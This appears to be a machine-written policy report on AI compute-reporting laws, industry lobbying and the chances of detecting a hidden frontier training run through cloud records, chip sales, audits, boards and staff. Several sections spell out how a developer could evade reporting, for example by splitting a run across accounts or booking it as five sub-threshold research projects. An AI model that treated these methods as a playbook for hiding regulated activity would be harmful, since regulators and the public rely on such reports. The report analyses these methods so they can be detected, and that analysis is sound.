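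Large developers would have to register with the Commerce Department. A new official there could raise the compute threshold but not lower it, and would have to consider an increase at least every two years. Companies would therefore have an ongoing reason to lobby the department. Anyone who wanted to lower the threshold as training became more efficient would have to ask Congress to change the law.

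Under the bill, states may not "adopt or enforce" laws that impose "new substantive obligations" in the three areas. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets, although the word "new" might seem to spare existing laws. The bill would have given companies one set of rules instead of several, which was the industry's main request.

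Safety groups and state politicians seem to have had more influence on the later changes. Two technology trade associations, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the June draft (Hendrix, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026). Opponents included the AFL-CIO, the largest American trade union federation. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, ran advertisements in Trahan's home state (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) praised the draft's safety provisions but judged it harmful overall because it overrode so much state law.

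In an announcement carried by Capitol Releases, the sponsors said they had narrowed that part of the bill in response to seven weeks of feedback. Bullock then called the new version "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced".

Trahan's November outline goes further, proposing what Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) calls "floor preemption", under which federal law would set a minimum and states could demand more. She released it on 19 November, about two weeks after Democrats won both chambers of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they will hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of 100 Senate seats. The roundup also cites a Politico report that Trahan may proceed without Obernolte, who had not endorsed the changes.

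The new majorities do not guarantee a law. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, President Trump can veto them, and sponsors must reintroduce any bill that does not pass before the new Congress begins in January. At a panel on 1 December, a Utah legislator and a privacy advocate both doubted that a comprehensive law would pass within a year, while CCIA's head expected some federal movement but was unsure how far it would go (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

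### What companies and their political committees spend

Companies that lobby the federal government must disclose their spending every quarter. The figures below come from 2026 filings, as reported in *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet* (digi.no), *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (Infobae, 2026) and *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). A dash means these reports give no figure.

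| Company | January to June | July to September |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $3.53 million | $2.11 million |
| OpenAI | $2.22 million | $1.53 million |
| Google | About $6.5 million | – |
| Microsoft | About $5 million | – |
| Meta | – | $5.9 million |
| Nvidia | – | $2.15 million |

Anthropic spent $5.64 million on lobbying in nine months, almost four times The Future Society's estimate of the compliance cost for one 10^26 FLOP model. It did not necessarily spend that money on avoiding compliance, since its latest filing also covers child safety, chip exports and electricity prices. OpenAI's covers cybersecurity tests and antitrust protection for companies that share information. The filings do not show how much either company spent on compute thresholds, or which side it took on any issue.

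Campaign spending is much larger. Most of it goes through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation, spent at least $54 million on the 2026 elections, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Its backers include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its rival Public First, which favours stricter rules, put its own spending at more than $63 million. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Anthropic gave millions to a non-profit associated with Public First, on condition that the non-profit did not use the money for elections.

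The networks spent most heavily on the congressional race of Alex Bores, the state legislator behind the RAISE Act. Sledge's analysis of election filings puts their combined spending at $21.3 million. NDTV Profit gives a slightly higher total, with $8 million spent against Bores and $15 million for him. He lost the primary in June even though his supporters outspent his opponents. Wiener, the author of California's bills, won a seat in Congress with Public First's help.

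Leading the Future had the better overall record, with 41 of its 48 candidates elected, against 10 of 17 for Public First. But it backed many candidates in safe seats, who would probably have won anyway, and some winners may not vote as it hopes. It spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds in Florida's race for governor, but he endorsed state AI rules that the group's funders oppose.

### What lobbying can return

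The best-known estimate of the return on lobbying comes from *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures* (2009), in which Raquel Alexander, Stephen Mazza and Susan Scholz examined a tax holiday that Congress passed in 2004. For a limited time, American companies could bring home foreign profits and pay tax on only 15% of them, which cut the effective rate from 35% to 5.25%.

The researchers used companies' audited tax disclosures to calculate the savings, then compared them with reported lobbying expenses. Companies that had lobbied for the holiday saved more than $220 for every dollar they spent on lobbying.

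That figure attributes the entire saving to lobbying. If a company's own spending raised the chance of the law by only one percentage point, the expected return would fall to $2.20 per dollar, which is still a profit. The calculation also assumes that companies would otherwise have paid the full rate, although many would have left the money abroad. And the researchers chose a successful campaign, so their result excludes money spent on failed ones.

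A company can calculate in advance how much a tax holiday will save it, but a higher compute threshold would save a leading developer nothing unless it exceeded the compute used to train that developer's largest models. This may be why the largest companies have argued more about the duties that apply above the threshold than about where it is set.

### Whether lobbying replaces evasion

Lobbying is a poor substitute for evasion if a developer wants to get ahead of its rivals, for instance by releasing a model first, because a softer rule would also help any rivals it covers. Similarly, more than 800 companies used the 2004 tax holiday, including many that had not lobbied for it.

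Lobbying is also slow. New York took nine months to get from the bill its legislature passed to the final version, long enough for three consecutive 90-day training runs. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that in September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing on his bill in November and a vote in December, but called the process "frustratingly slow". A developer with a run already under way would have to comply or evade while it waited for the threshold to change.

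Publicity is another drawback of lobbying. After the Bores race, OpenAI employees objected so strongly to Brockman's support for Leading the Future that he withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million.

A company could also lobby and evade at the same time. In *Corporate Lobbying and Fraud Detection* (2011), Frank Yu and Xiaoyun Yu compared American companies involved in large frauds between 1998 and 2004. Those that lobbied avoided detection for 117 days longer on average. Fraudulent companies also spent 77% more on lobbying than other companies, and spent more during the fraud than at other times. The study includes only frauds that were eventually detected, and it cannot prove that lobbying caused the delays. But if political influence makes enforcement less likely, lobbying lowers p × L and makes evasion more attractive, which is the opposite of what the substitution claim implies.

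Some developers have asked for binding rules. Anthropic supported SB 53, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the US Senate in May 2023 that the government should license the most capable models. A month later, *Time* reported that OpenAI had urged EU officials in 2022 not to treat its general-purpose systems as high-risk. A company can sincerely want regulation and still oppose the version that would burden it most. A company that supports a rule is less likely to evade it, since it presumably thinks it can accept the duties, but its support is little evidence of whether it would evade a stricter rule.

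### What companies do after they lose

Companies that lose a policy fight in one part of government have usually tried another. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, a defeat for the industry. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a single national standard. In May, the trade association CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill. He signed it, and CCIA has continued to argue for national rules.

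Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, but the state rewrote the law before any judge ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The privacy group EPIC said the new version dropped many important safety and testing requirements. xAI got a weaker law without winning in court, though it is unclear how much the suits contributed.

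Opponents can also stop a bill before it becomes law. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Utah's HB 286, which had the same 10^26 threshold, died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable". Its sponsor has since won a state senate seat and plans to reintroduce it. Leading the Future intends to keep spending in the 2028 campaign, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*.

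No company is publicly known to have responded to a political defeat by hiding a training run, though a successful attempt would stay secret. Fighting a law in public would make some kinds of evasion harder. A company that told legislators a threshold would cover its models could not easily claim later that it had thought they were exempt.

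## What cloud providers and chip suppliers could see

A developer that hid a training run from a regulator would often have to hide it from its suppliers too. Many developers rent their chips from cloud providers, which know how much computing each customer has bought. But a provider usually can't tell what the customer trained, and no compute reporting law appears to require it to report its suspicions. Its records would therefore be most useful to a regulator that already had a reason to ask for them.

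### What a provider records

For *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues examined providers' privacy policies and interviewed six commercial providers. They found that providers already collect most of the information below for purposes such as billing, maintenance and fraud detection.

| Information | Examples | Do providers collect it? | Could a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
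| Identity | Name, billing address, payment details, IP addresses | Yes | Much of it |
| Billing records | Type of hardware, hours of use | Yes | Hardly, if at all |
| Measurements of the whole cluster | Power use, network traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, probably at some cost in speed |
| Measurements of each machine | How busy its chips and memory are | Some do | Partly, probably at some cost in speed |
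| Content | Code, training data, training settings | No | Not applicable |

Billing records are especially useful because they are so hard to falsify. A provider can put them into the hardware-based formula from the EU guidelines. For a customer that rented 40,000 H100s for 90 days and achieved 34% of peak speed, the calculation is:

40,000 × (9.89 × 10^14) × (7.78 × 10^6) × 0.34 ≈ 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP

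No model trained only on those chips could have used more than this total. But the customer might have trained one model just above the American threshold, trained ten smaller ones, or used the chips to answer users' questions.

Software can help tell these uses apart. Heim and colleagues cite a classifier that used technical measurements to identify ten types of AI job with 95% accuracy. Even at that accuracy, most alarms could be false. If 10 out of 1,000 large jobs were reportable and the software misclassified about 5% of both reportable and other jobs, it would flag nine or ten reportable jobs and about 50 others. Accuracy could be lower in practice because researchers ran most of the test jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware. Ansari adds that nobody has systematically tested such software against customers who disguise their work.

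Providers could settle the matter by looking at a customer's code or data, but they have designed their services to prevent this. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) describes how Amazon, Microsoft and Google let customers encrypt stored data. All three also offer "confidential computing", which keeps data hidden from the provider even while the chips process it.

### Adding up the parts of a split run

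Seferis and Fist propose a way to use these records to detect a run that a customer has split into smaller jobs:

1. The provider identifies the customer and asks what each job is for.
2. It checks the job's total operations, operations per second and network speed between machines against three limits. It classes a job as training if the customer declares it as training or if it reaches all three limits. A job that reaches only one or two is "potentially training".
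3. The provider adds up the customer's suspected training jobs that ran one after another. It also adds up those that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data, and then combines the linked jobs of both kinds.
4. If any of these sums reaches the legal threshold, or a separate limit on operations per second, the provider marks the customer for inspection.

The limit for a single job has to be far below the legal threshold, because small jobs can add up to a large one. Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10^24 FLOP for a legal threshold of 10^26. Suppose a customer runs three consecutive jobs of 4 × 10^25 FLOP under different accounts. Each is below the American threshold but above 10^24, so the provider includes it in the sum. If identity checks have linked the three accounts, the total of 1.2 × 10^26 triggers an inspection.

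The limit on operations per second is meant to stop anyone from secretly training a frontier model in less than three or four years. For 10^26 FLOP in three years, it would be:

10^26 ÷ (9.47 × 10^7 seconds) ≈ 1.06 × 10^18 operations per second

About 1,070 H100s reach that speed at their peak. The equivalent for the EU threshold would be about 107. Seferis and Fist accept false alarms to avoid missing a run, and expect few inspections because few companies can afford frontier training. But many companies that could never afford it probably rent a thousand chips, so there might be many more inspections than Seferis and Fist expect.

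As Seferis and Fist concede, the method would fail if training sites hardly needed to communicate.

### Which assumptions hold today

| Assumption | Does it hold? |
|---|---|
| Fewer than ten providers can host frontier training | Nearly |
| Providers can record the necessary measurements | Mostly, but some contracts restrict it |
| Providers check customers' identities | Probably, for the largest customers |
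| Providers report large jobs to each other or to a central body | Only partly, and not as a general system |
| Developers want to finish training within about 18 months | Yes, for companies competing at the frontier |

Heim and Pilz's figure of around a dozen capable companies, reported by Transformer, is only slightly above the assumed number. Seferis and Fist say the precise number is unimportant, but sharing records becomes more important as developers use more providers. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Will Use CoreWeave’s AI Capacity to Power Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which already worked with Amazon and Google, agreed in April 2026 to rent capacity from the cloud company CoreWeave. If Anthropic divided a run among the three, each could see only its own part.

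Seferis and Fist think sharing would be technically easy, because providers could exchange anonymous customer codes along with the size of each job. They see politics as the main obstacle, since the United States, the EU and China would have to agree on a common system. Kryś and colleagues warned in 2025 that work on identity checks and monitoring was too slow.

Weak identity checks matter less for a large developer, which can hardly sign a contract worth billions of dollars under a false name. The more serious gap is that providers do not exchange records with each other.

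### What cloud contracts allow

Standard cloud terms let a provider act against illegal use. AWS's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2021) bans "any illegal or fraudulent activity" and lets Amazon investigate suspected violations and disable access, but it doesn't require Amazon to tell the authorities. Under AWS's *Service Terms*, a customer normally has two business days to deal with unlawful content before Amazon may remove it or suspend the service.

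These terms are poorly suited to compute reporting. Under a reporting law, the training run itself is legal, and the developer breaks the law only by failing to report it. The developer could therefore argue that it had not used the cloud service for anything illegal.

The largest customers negotiate their own terms. CoreWeave's master services agreements with OpenAI and Meta, both included in securities filings, differ in how much they let CoreWeave do.

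| | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's compliance with law | Must obey all applicable laws | Must not use the service in a way that breaks the law |
| Monitoring | Only statistics on CoreWeave's own performance, such as uptime and capacity utilisation | CoreWeave may monitor use, but its statistics must not identify Meta |
| Checking customer data for legal issues | No duty and no right | No duty |
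| Suspension over suspected illegality | Only if a legal order or binding regulatory demand requires it | If a government order or law enforcement request requires it |
| Disclosure to authorities | When the law requires it | Also when necessary to deal with fraud, security or technical problems |

A missed report would probably breach OpenAI's promise to obey all applicable laws. But CoreWeave has no right to audit OpenAI's data to check for a missed report, and could not suspend the service on suspicion alone. It may suspend the service at a regulator's demand only if that regulator has authority over CoreWeave. An office that supervises AI developers might lack authority over a company that rents out chips, and could need a court order.

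If the law allows, CoreWeave must also try to warn OpenAI before making a compelled disclosure, so that OpenAI can challenge it. A developer might therefore learn of an investigation before the regulator received any records.

Under Meta's contract with CoreWeave, either company may terminate for a serious breach that the other fails to correct within a notice period. If CoreWeave terminated, Meta would still owe the remaining fees, minus what CoreWeave earned by reselling Meta's reserved capacity. That could be a large loss, but Meta might avoid it by filing the missing report during the notice period.

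### Whether a provider must report its customer

None of the compute reporting laws in the EU, California, New York or Illinois appears to require a cloud provider to report a customer's suspected breach. By contrast, US law requires online platforms to report child sexual abuse material they discover.

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers that trained large models that could be used in malicious cyber activity. The rule would not have covered American developers such as OpenAI. According to Lu, reports would have included the customer's name, address and source of payment. Providers would have had to report only what they knew and would not have had to search for suspicious runs. Lu still described the rule as a draft in autumn 2025, after President Trump had revoked one of the two executive orders behind it.

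A broader duty could face constitutional challenges in the United States. Lu argues that the government could probably require providers to report objective figures such as processing power and training time. Forcing them to open encrypted customer data might be an unreasonable search, and forcing them to write decryption tools might violate their freedom of speech. A law that required only billing records would avoid most of these problems and still obtain the information that customers find hardest to falsify. CoreWeave could comply with such a law under both of its contracts.

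### Providers with a stake in the developer

Without a duty to report, a provider has commercial reasons to stay silent. CoreWeave (2025) put the total value of its contracts with OpenAI at up to $22.4 billion. A provider that reported a customer on suspicion would risk losing that kind of income, and other customers might also leave.

Shared ownership adds to the conflict of interest. Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, so each could lose money if a regulator penalised the developer it backs. Google also competes with Anthropic and might gain from exposing it. But confidentiality terms like those in CoreWeave's contracts would limit what a provider could disclose voluntarily.

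A developer that trains in its own data centres has no outside provider that could report it. This applies to much of the computing at Google and Meta, although Meta also rents from CoreWeave. Heim and colleagues would extend providers' duties to companies that supply their own computing, so that a developer could not avoid them by calling its use internal. But the company would be checking itself. Its employees or financial auditors might still notice a discrepancy.

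For these developers, cloud records add almost nothing to the chance of detection. They add more for a developer that rents all its compute, but mainly once an investigation has begun.

### Chip sales and satellite images

Chip sales records cover the computing that cloud records miss, because even a developer with its own data centres has to buy chips. Heim and Egan point out in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* that sales controls apply to a chip's first destination but not to its later redistribution. The buyer may also differ from the user. If OpenAI trains on chips that CoreWeave owns, the sales records list CoreWeave as the buyer.

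Chip suppliers can have a financial interest in their customers too. Nvidia owns shares in CoreWeave and has agreed to buy $6.3 billion of cloud services from it, according to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Says Nvidia Cloud Contract Valued at $6.3 Billion* (2025).

Even perfect sales records would show only a firm's computing capacity, not how it used the chips. At half their peak speed, 100,000 H100s can perform about 1.6 × 10^27 operations in a year. Their owner could use them to train 15 models just above the American threshold, or to serve users all year and train none.

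Satellite images have the same limitation. They can reveal buildings, power equipment and cooling systems, and Ansari notes that infrared images can expose an undeclared data centre by its heat. An analyst can then estimate the site's power supply and convert it into computing capacity. A 100-megawatt site could hold about 71,000 H100 chips if each needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling. Running at half their maximum speed, those chips would take 33 days to perform 10^26 operations.

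The image would not show whether they had done so. According to Ansari, even direct power measurements cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, without further evidence. No published study measures how often such methods raise false alarms.

Evidence that a company has only a few hundred chips can show that it did not train a 10^26 FLOP model, since doing so would have taken unreasonably long. Evidence of capacity reveals little about whether a large developer trained one, because such a company has far more capacity than it would need.

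Meters inside the chips could show how much of a firm's computing capacity it uses. Ansari says that H100s already contain counters for the operations they perform, but engineers designed them to find faults, and they have little protection against tampering. He cites an estimate that secure hardware controls would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread enough.

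## What investors, auditors and boards could see

A hidden training run might also leave traces in a developer's accounts, since the company pays for the chips and electricity. Financial auditors check whether a company has recorded its spending fairly, not which model it trained. A breach of a compute reporting law would more likely come out through the company's lawyers, its directors or the banks that sell its shares. Safety auditors could examine training records directly, but most arrangements for such audits are voluntary or have not started.

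### What a financial audit tests

A financial auditor gives an opinion on whether a company's accounts are free of material misstatement. An error is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Auditors usually start from a figure such as 5% of pre-tax profit and look hardest at items that could be wrong by more than that. Under staff guidance from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a smaller error can also be material if it hides an unlawful transaction.

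An auditor can test a company's spending on compute without a FLOP count. The auditor compares a sample of invoices with contracts and payments, and checks that the company has recorded each cost in the right year. If the company owns its chips, the auditor also checks that they exist and that their recorded value falls at a reasonable rate as they age.

### A $500 million run in a $20 billion budget

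Suppose a developer has revenue of $40 billion, a pre-tax profit of $4 billion and an annual compute budget of $20 billion. That budget is slightly above Anthropic's recent rate of spending. According to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*, Anthropic spent almost $9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 and $7.3 billion in all of 2025.

A $500 million training run would take 2.5% of the budget. Under the 5% rule, the auditor's materiality threshold would be $200 million, so a run booked as one project would be large enough to attract some attention. If the company booked it as five $100 million research projects, each would fall below the threshold. The invoices would still be genuine and the total correct.

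The invoices might even contain enough information to estimate the compute. If the company rented H100s at $2 an hour and ran them at half their peak speed, each project would come to:

($100 million ÷ $2) × 3,600 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.5 ≈ 8.9 × 10^25 FLOP

Each of the five projects would be just below the American threshold, while the whole run would use about 4.5 × 10^26 FLOP. But the auditor has no reason to do this calculation, and the invoices would not show whether the projects had produced one model or several.

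| How the company books the run | Effect on the group's accounts | Would the auditor object? |
|---|---|---|
| One research project | None | No |
| Five research projects | None | No |
| Research by a wholly owned subsidiary | None, since the group's accounts include the subsidiary | No |
| Cost of serving customers | Moves $500 million from research to cost of sales | Probably, if it noticed |

The last booking is riskier because investors watch gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers. Moving $500 million into the cost of sales would lower that margin by 1.25 percentage points, and the error would be more than twice the materiality figure. A developer that disguised training as customer traffic would therefore have to misstate its accounts or keep accounts that contradicted what it reported.

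### How a breach could still come out

Under section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, auditors who come across a possible illegal act at a public company must determine whether it is likely to have happened. Unless the act is clearly inconsequential, they must also make sure the board's audit committee knows about it. If the act has a material effect on the accounts and the company does not deal with it, the auditor may have to report formally to the board. The board then has one business day to inform the SEC. If it does not, the auditor must send the SEC its report.

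Auditors have to search only for illegal acts that directly and materially affect a company's financial statements, such as tax violations. A missed compute report affects the statements only indirectly, through a possible fine, so an auditor would normally act on it only after finding some sign of it. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates auditors, proposed a wider duty to search in 2023 but put the proposal on hold the next year after companies and audit firms objected.

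The size of the possible fine also matters. New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million, or 0.5% of the $200 million materiality figure. EU fines can reach 3% of global turnover (Wright 2026, *AI Round-Up*). For the company in the example, that would be $1.2 billion, six times the materiality figure, so an auditor could not treat it as immaterial.

Companies must also disclose some legal risks themselves. American accounting rules require a company to record a loss from a legal claim if the loss is probable and the company can estimate it, and to describe the claim if a loss is reasonably possible. A company can leave out a claim that nobody has made yet unless somebody probably will, so a well-hidden breach might never have to appear in the accounts. The auditor writes to the company's lawyers, but they usually comment on such claims only if the company has identified them.

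Internal controls could make it harder to falsify accounting records. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires public companies to assess their controls over financial reporting, and a large company's auditor must give its own opinion on them. One control might require a manager to approve each research project and record its purpose. To pass off one training run as five projects, staff would then have to write five misleading descriptions. But the rules cover the reliability of the accounts, not compliance with AI laws, and new public companies get extra time to comply. Anthropic listed in November 2026, so the first auditor's opinion on its controls would normally cover 2027 and appear in early 2028.

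A company faces more pointed questions when it offers shares. If a prospectus is materially false, investors can sue the company, its directors and the underwriters, which are the banks that sell the shares. Directors and underwriters can defend themselves by showing that they investigated reasonably, so the banks' lawyers question managers and read contracts and correspondence with regulators. Anthropic's offering has 22 underwriters, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. A company hiding a training run would probably have to deceive these lawyers as well as the regulator. But the lawyers are unlikely to inspect training logs unless something makes them suspicious, and the intensive questioning ends once the shares are sold.

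### What the listings have disclosed

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and began trading on 19 November after raising a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI announced in June that it had filed confidentially for an IPO, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Files Confidential SEC Paperwork for IPO* (2026), but it then delayed its plans. The Standard's *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027* (2026) reports that Brockman, OpenAI's president, expects the company to be ready to go public in 2027.

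Until OpenAI files publicly, outsiders depend largely on leaks and on what its suppliers disclose. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that the journalist Ed Zitron revealed OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 and that the *Financial Times* verified them.

Anthropic's disclosures reveal much more about its compute spending than about what it trains. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts the commitments in the company's amended filing of 2 November at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. That $69.8 billion would pay for about 140 training runs at $500 million each.

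Readers of the original October filing reached quite different totals. *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (The New Republic, 2026) gives $475 billion of agreements for computing capacity, while *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. If readers can't easily agree on the total, they have little chance of identifying a single training run within it.

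The filing also describes individual contracts, in which Anthropic agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI by 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). A supplier's filing had already revealed an earlier version of the SpaceXAI deal. According to *Meet the father of Claude*, on the investment website inter.capital, SpaceX disclosed in its May prospectus that Anthropic would pay it $1.25 billion a month.

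A developer cannot count on keeping a large contract secret if the supplier is a public company. But suppliers disclose only the contracts that matter to their own investors. A $100 million order might matter to a small cloud company but would be far too small for Amazon to mention.

The passages about AI law that Lansing (2026) quotes in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* are general. Anthropic warns that rules of the kind it supports could raise its compliance costs and affect when it releases models. Investors can learn from such a warning that regulation could be expensive, but not whether the company has filed every report it owes. The SEC doesn't check this either, and the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has judged the prospectus's accuracy or adequacy.

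### Data centres outside the balance sheet

Some developers finance data centres through special-purpose vehicles, separate legal entities that hold particular assets or debts. In October 2025 Meta announced a $27 billion joint venture for Hyperion, its data centre in Louisiana. Funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital own 80% and Meta owns 20%. The venture owns the buildings and the long-lived power, cooling and network equipment, and Meta rents them. The initial lease lasts four years, with options to extend. Meta guarantees part of the site's value if Meta leaves within the first 16 years.

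Meta does not include the venture's assets and debts on its balance sheet, because under the accounting rules that depends on who controls the activities that most affect the venture's finances. Investors can still read about the lease and the guarantee. Meta announced the arrangement, whereas Enron used separate entities to conceal debt. But an investor who estimated Meta's capacity from the buildings on its balance sheet would miss one of its largest sites.

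Meta's announcement did not list chips among the venture's property, so Meta's own accounts may still give some idea of its computing power. They would not if the venture owned the chips too. Press reports in the same month described a vehicle that would buy Nvidia chips and rent them to Musk's xAI, which would record rent instead of hardware.

Neither arrangement changes a reporting duty. The vehicles' lenders know little about training and want to know whether the tenant will pay and what the site would be worth without that tenant. The rent doesn't normally depend on how many models Meta trains there.

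### What directors must do

Delaware, where Anthropic and OpenAI are incorporated, requires directors to make a good-faith effort to monitor whether their company obeys the law, a duty named after the 1996 *Caremark* case. Directors can be personally liable if they set up no system for learning about legal problems, or if they have one and deliberately ignore its warnings.

Shareholders rarely win these cases because they must show that directors acted in bad faith, not just carelessly. They have done better where the board neglected the company's most important risk. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a case proceed against directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The board had no committee for food safety and no regular process for discussing it.

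A court could well regard model safety as equally central to an AI developer, but whether it would regard compute reports that way is less clear. If staff concealed a run from a board that had a sensible reporting system, the directors would probably not be liable. The duty mainly gives directors a reason to ask whether the company's compliance records include every large run.

Directors without a financial stake may be more willing to ask about compute reporting. At Anthropic, a trust whose trustees have no financial stake in the company elects four of the seven directors. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its board must also balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people the company's conduct affects. But these directors still depend largely on managers for information.

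### Auditors who examine safety

A safety auditor checks whether a developer tests its models properly and keeps its promises about risk. The rules for this work are less settled than those for financial auditing. At the 1 December panel Keith reports, CCIA's head said lawmakers first needed to define what an AI audit would measure. The Utah legislator raised the conflict of interest when companies choose and pay their own auditors. Companies pay their financial auditors too, but those auditors answer to a regulator that inspects their work, and the partner in charge must change every five years.

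The main arrangements differ in how much an auditor could learn about a training run:

| Reviewer | Status | Likely access to training records |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office and its evaluators | Powers in force since August 2026 | Strong: the office can demand documentation, including compute figures |
| Illinois auditor | Yearly from 2028 | Probably the records needed to check the developer's safety duties |
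| Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI | Voluntary pledges | Whatever the company agrees to |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Voluntary | Whatever the company agrees to |

The AI Office has the clearest legal route to the compute figure. According to Wright, the AI Office can also commission independent evaluations. But it still has to decide that a developer is worth investigating, and it starts with documents the developer wrote.

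Illinois's audits apply only to large developers that have trained a model above the threshold, so a company that hid its only such model would never hire the auditor who might find it. A company that had acknowledged one such model would already have an auditor, who could notice signs of a second, hidden one. In a safety audit, the auditor might also compare the models in use with those in the developer's records.

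AB 1405, a California bill introduced in 2025, proposed a public register of AI auditors. A register could help customers and regulators find qualified auditors and record complaints about bad ones, but it would not give anyone access to developers' files. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, concludes that California will need to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment.

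Anthropic pledged in September 2026 to embed outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI promised to match it. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as keeping that commitment but making the company's other proposals for slowing AI development depend on the rest of the industry. Unlike an evaluator who receives only finished models for testing, an embedded evaluator with access to job logs and engineers could notice that five projects all led to the same set of weights.

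The White House accord, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the same month, calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The outside auditor would assess whether the controls "are operating as intended", according to the Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The accord doesn't name a common auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. A signatory could satisfy its auditor without disclosing every training run.

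The board committee may be the most useful part of the accord for detecting evasion because it receives the auditors' reports. If the committee learned of an unreported run and did nothing, shareholders would have much better evidence that the directors had ignored a warning.

Anthropic has also circulated a draft federal bill that would require outside review. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) says evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each large developer and its models. The evaluators would have to report certain imminent risks within 72 hours, but a missing compute report would not obviously qualify.

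### Whether investors would want to know

Investors might prefer not to ask about evasion if evading makes their shares more valuable. Anthropic's prospectus gives them some reason to see openness as a disadvantage. In a passage that Lansing quotes, the company warns that regulators have used its disclosures to justify closer scrutiny than its "less transparent competitors" receive.

The possible gain from evasion is small for a company worth about $1.1 trillion, as Anthropic was at its offering price. In the earlier example, avoiding a year's delay was worth $1 billion, less than 0.1% of that value. If discovery lowered the share price by 1%, shareholders would lose about $11 billion, so evasion would benefit them on average only if the chance of detection were below about 9%.

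An investor who expects to sell before anyone finds out may not care about that loss. The deterrent is even weaker at a private company, where an investor might be hoping for a profitable listing. Amazon and Google, whose stakes in Anthropic were each worth more than $100 billion at the offering price, could gain from a larger training run both as investors and as sellers of computing to Anthropic.

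Directors cannot lawfully accept evasion on shareholders' behalf. In a 2011 case about the coal company Massey Energy, a Delaware judge wrote that directors may not run a company illegally, even if they believe it will be profitable.

A stock market listing also attracts short sellers, who borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back for less. They would profit from exposing a hidden training run, so they have a reason to look for one. They can interview former employees and compare a developer's filings with its suppliers', but they have no right to see training records. Ordinary shareholders who suspected a problem could do little more than sell. At Anthropic, a company controlled by the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so public shareholders could not outvote them to force an investigation.

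## How many employees would know and whether they would report it

Some of the developer's own staff would know about a hidden training run from the start, while auditors and short sellers would have to look for signs of it. Several hundred people might know that the company had split the run. Far fewer would know that it had done so to avoid a reporting duty, and those who did could lose a lot of money by saying so.

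### Who would know what

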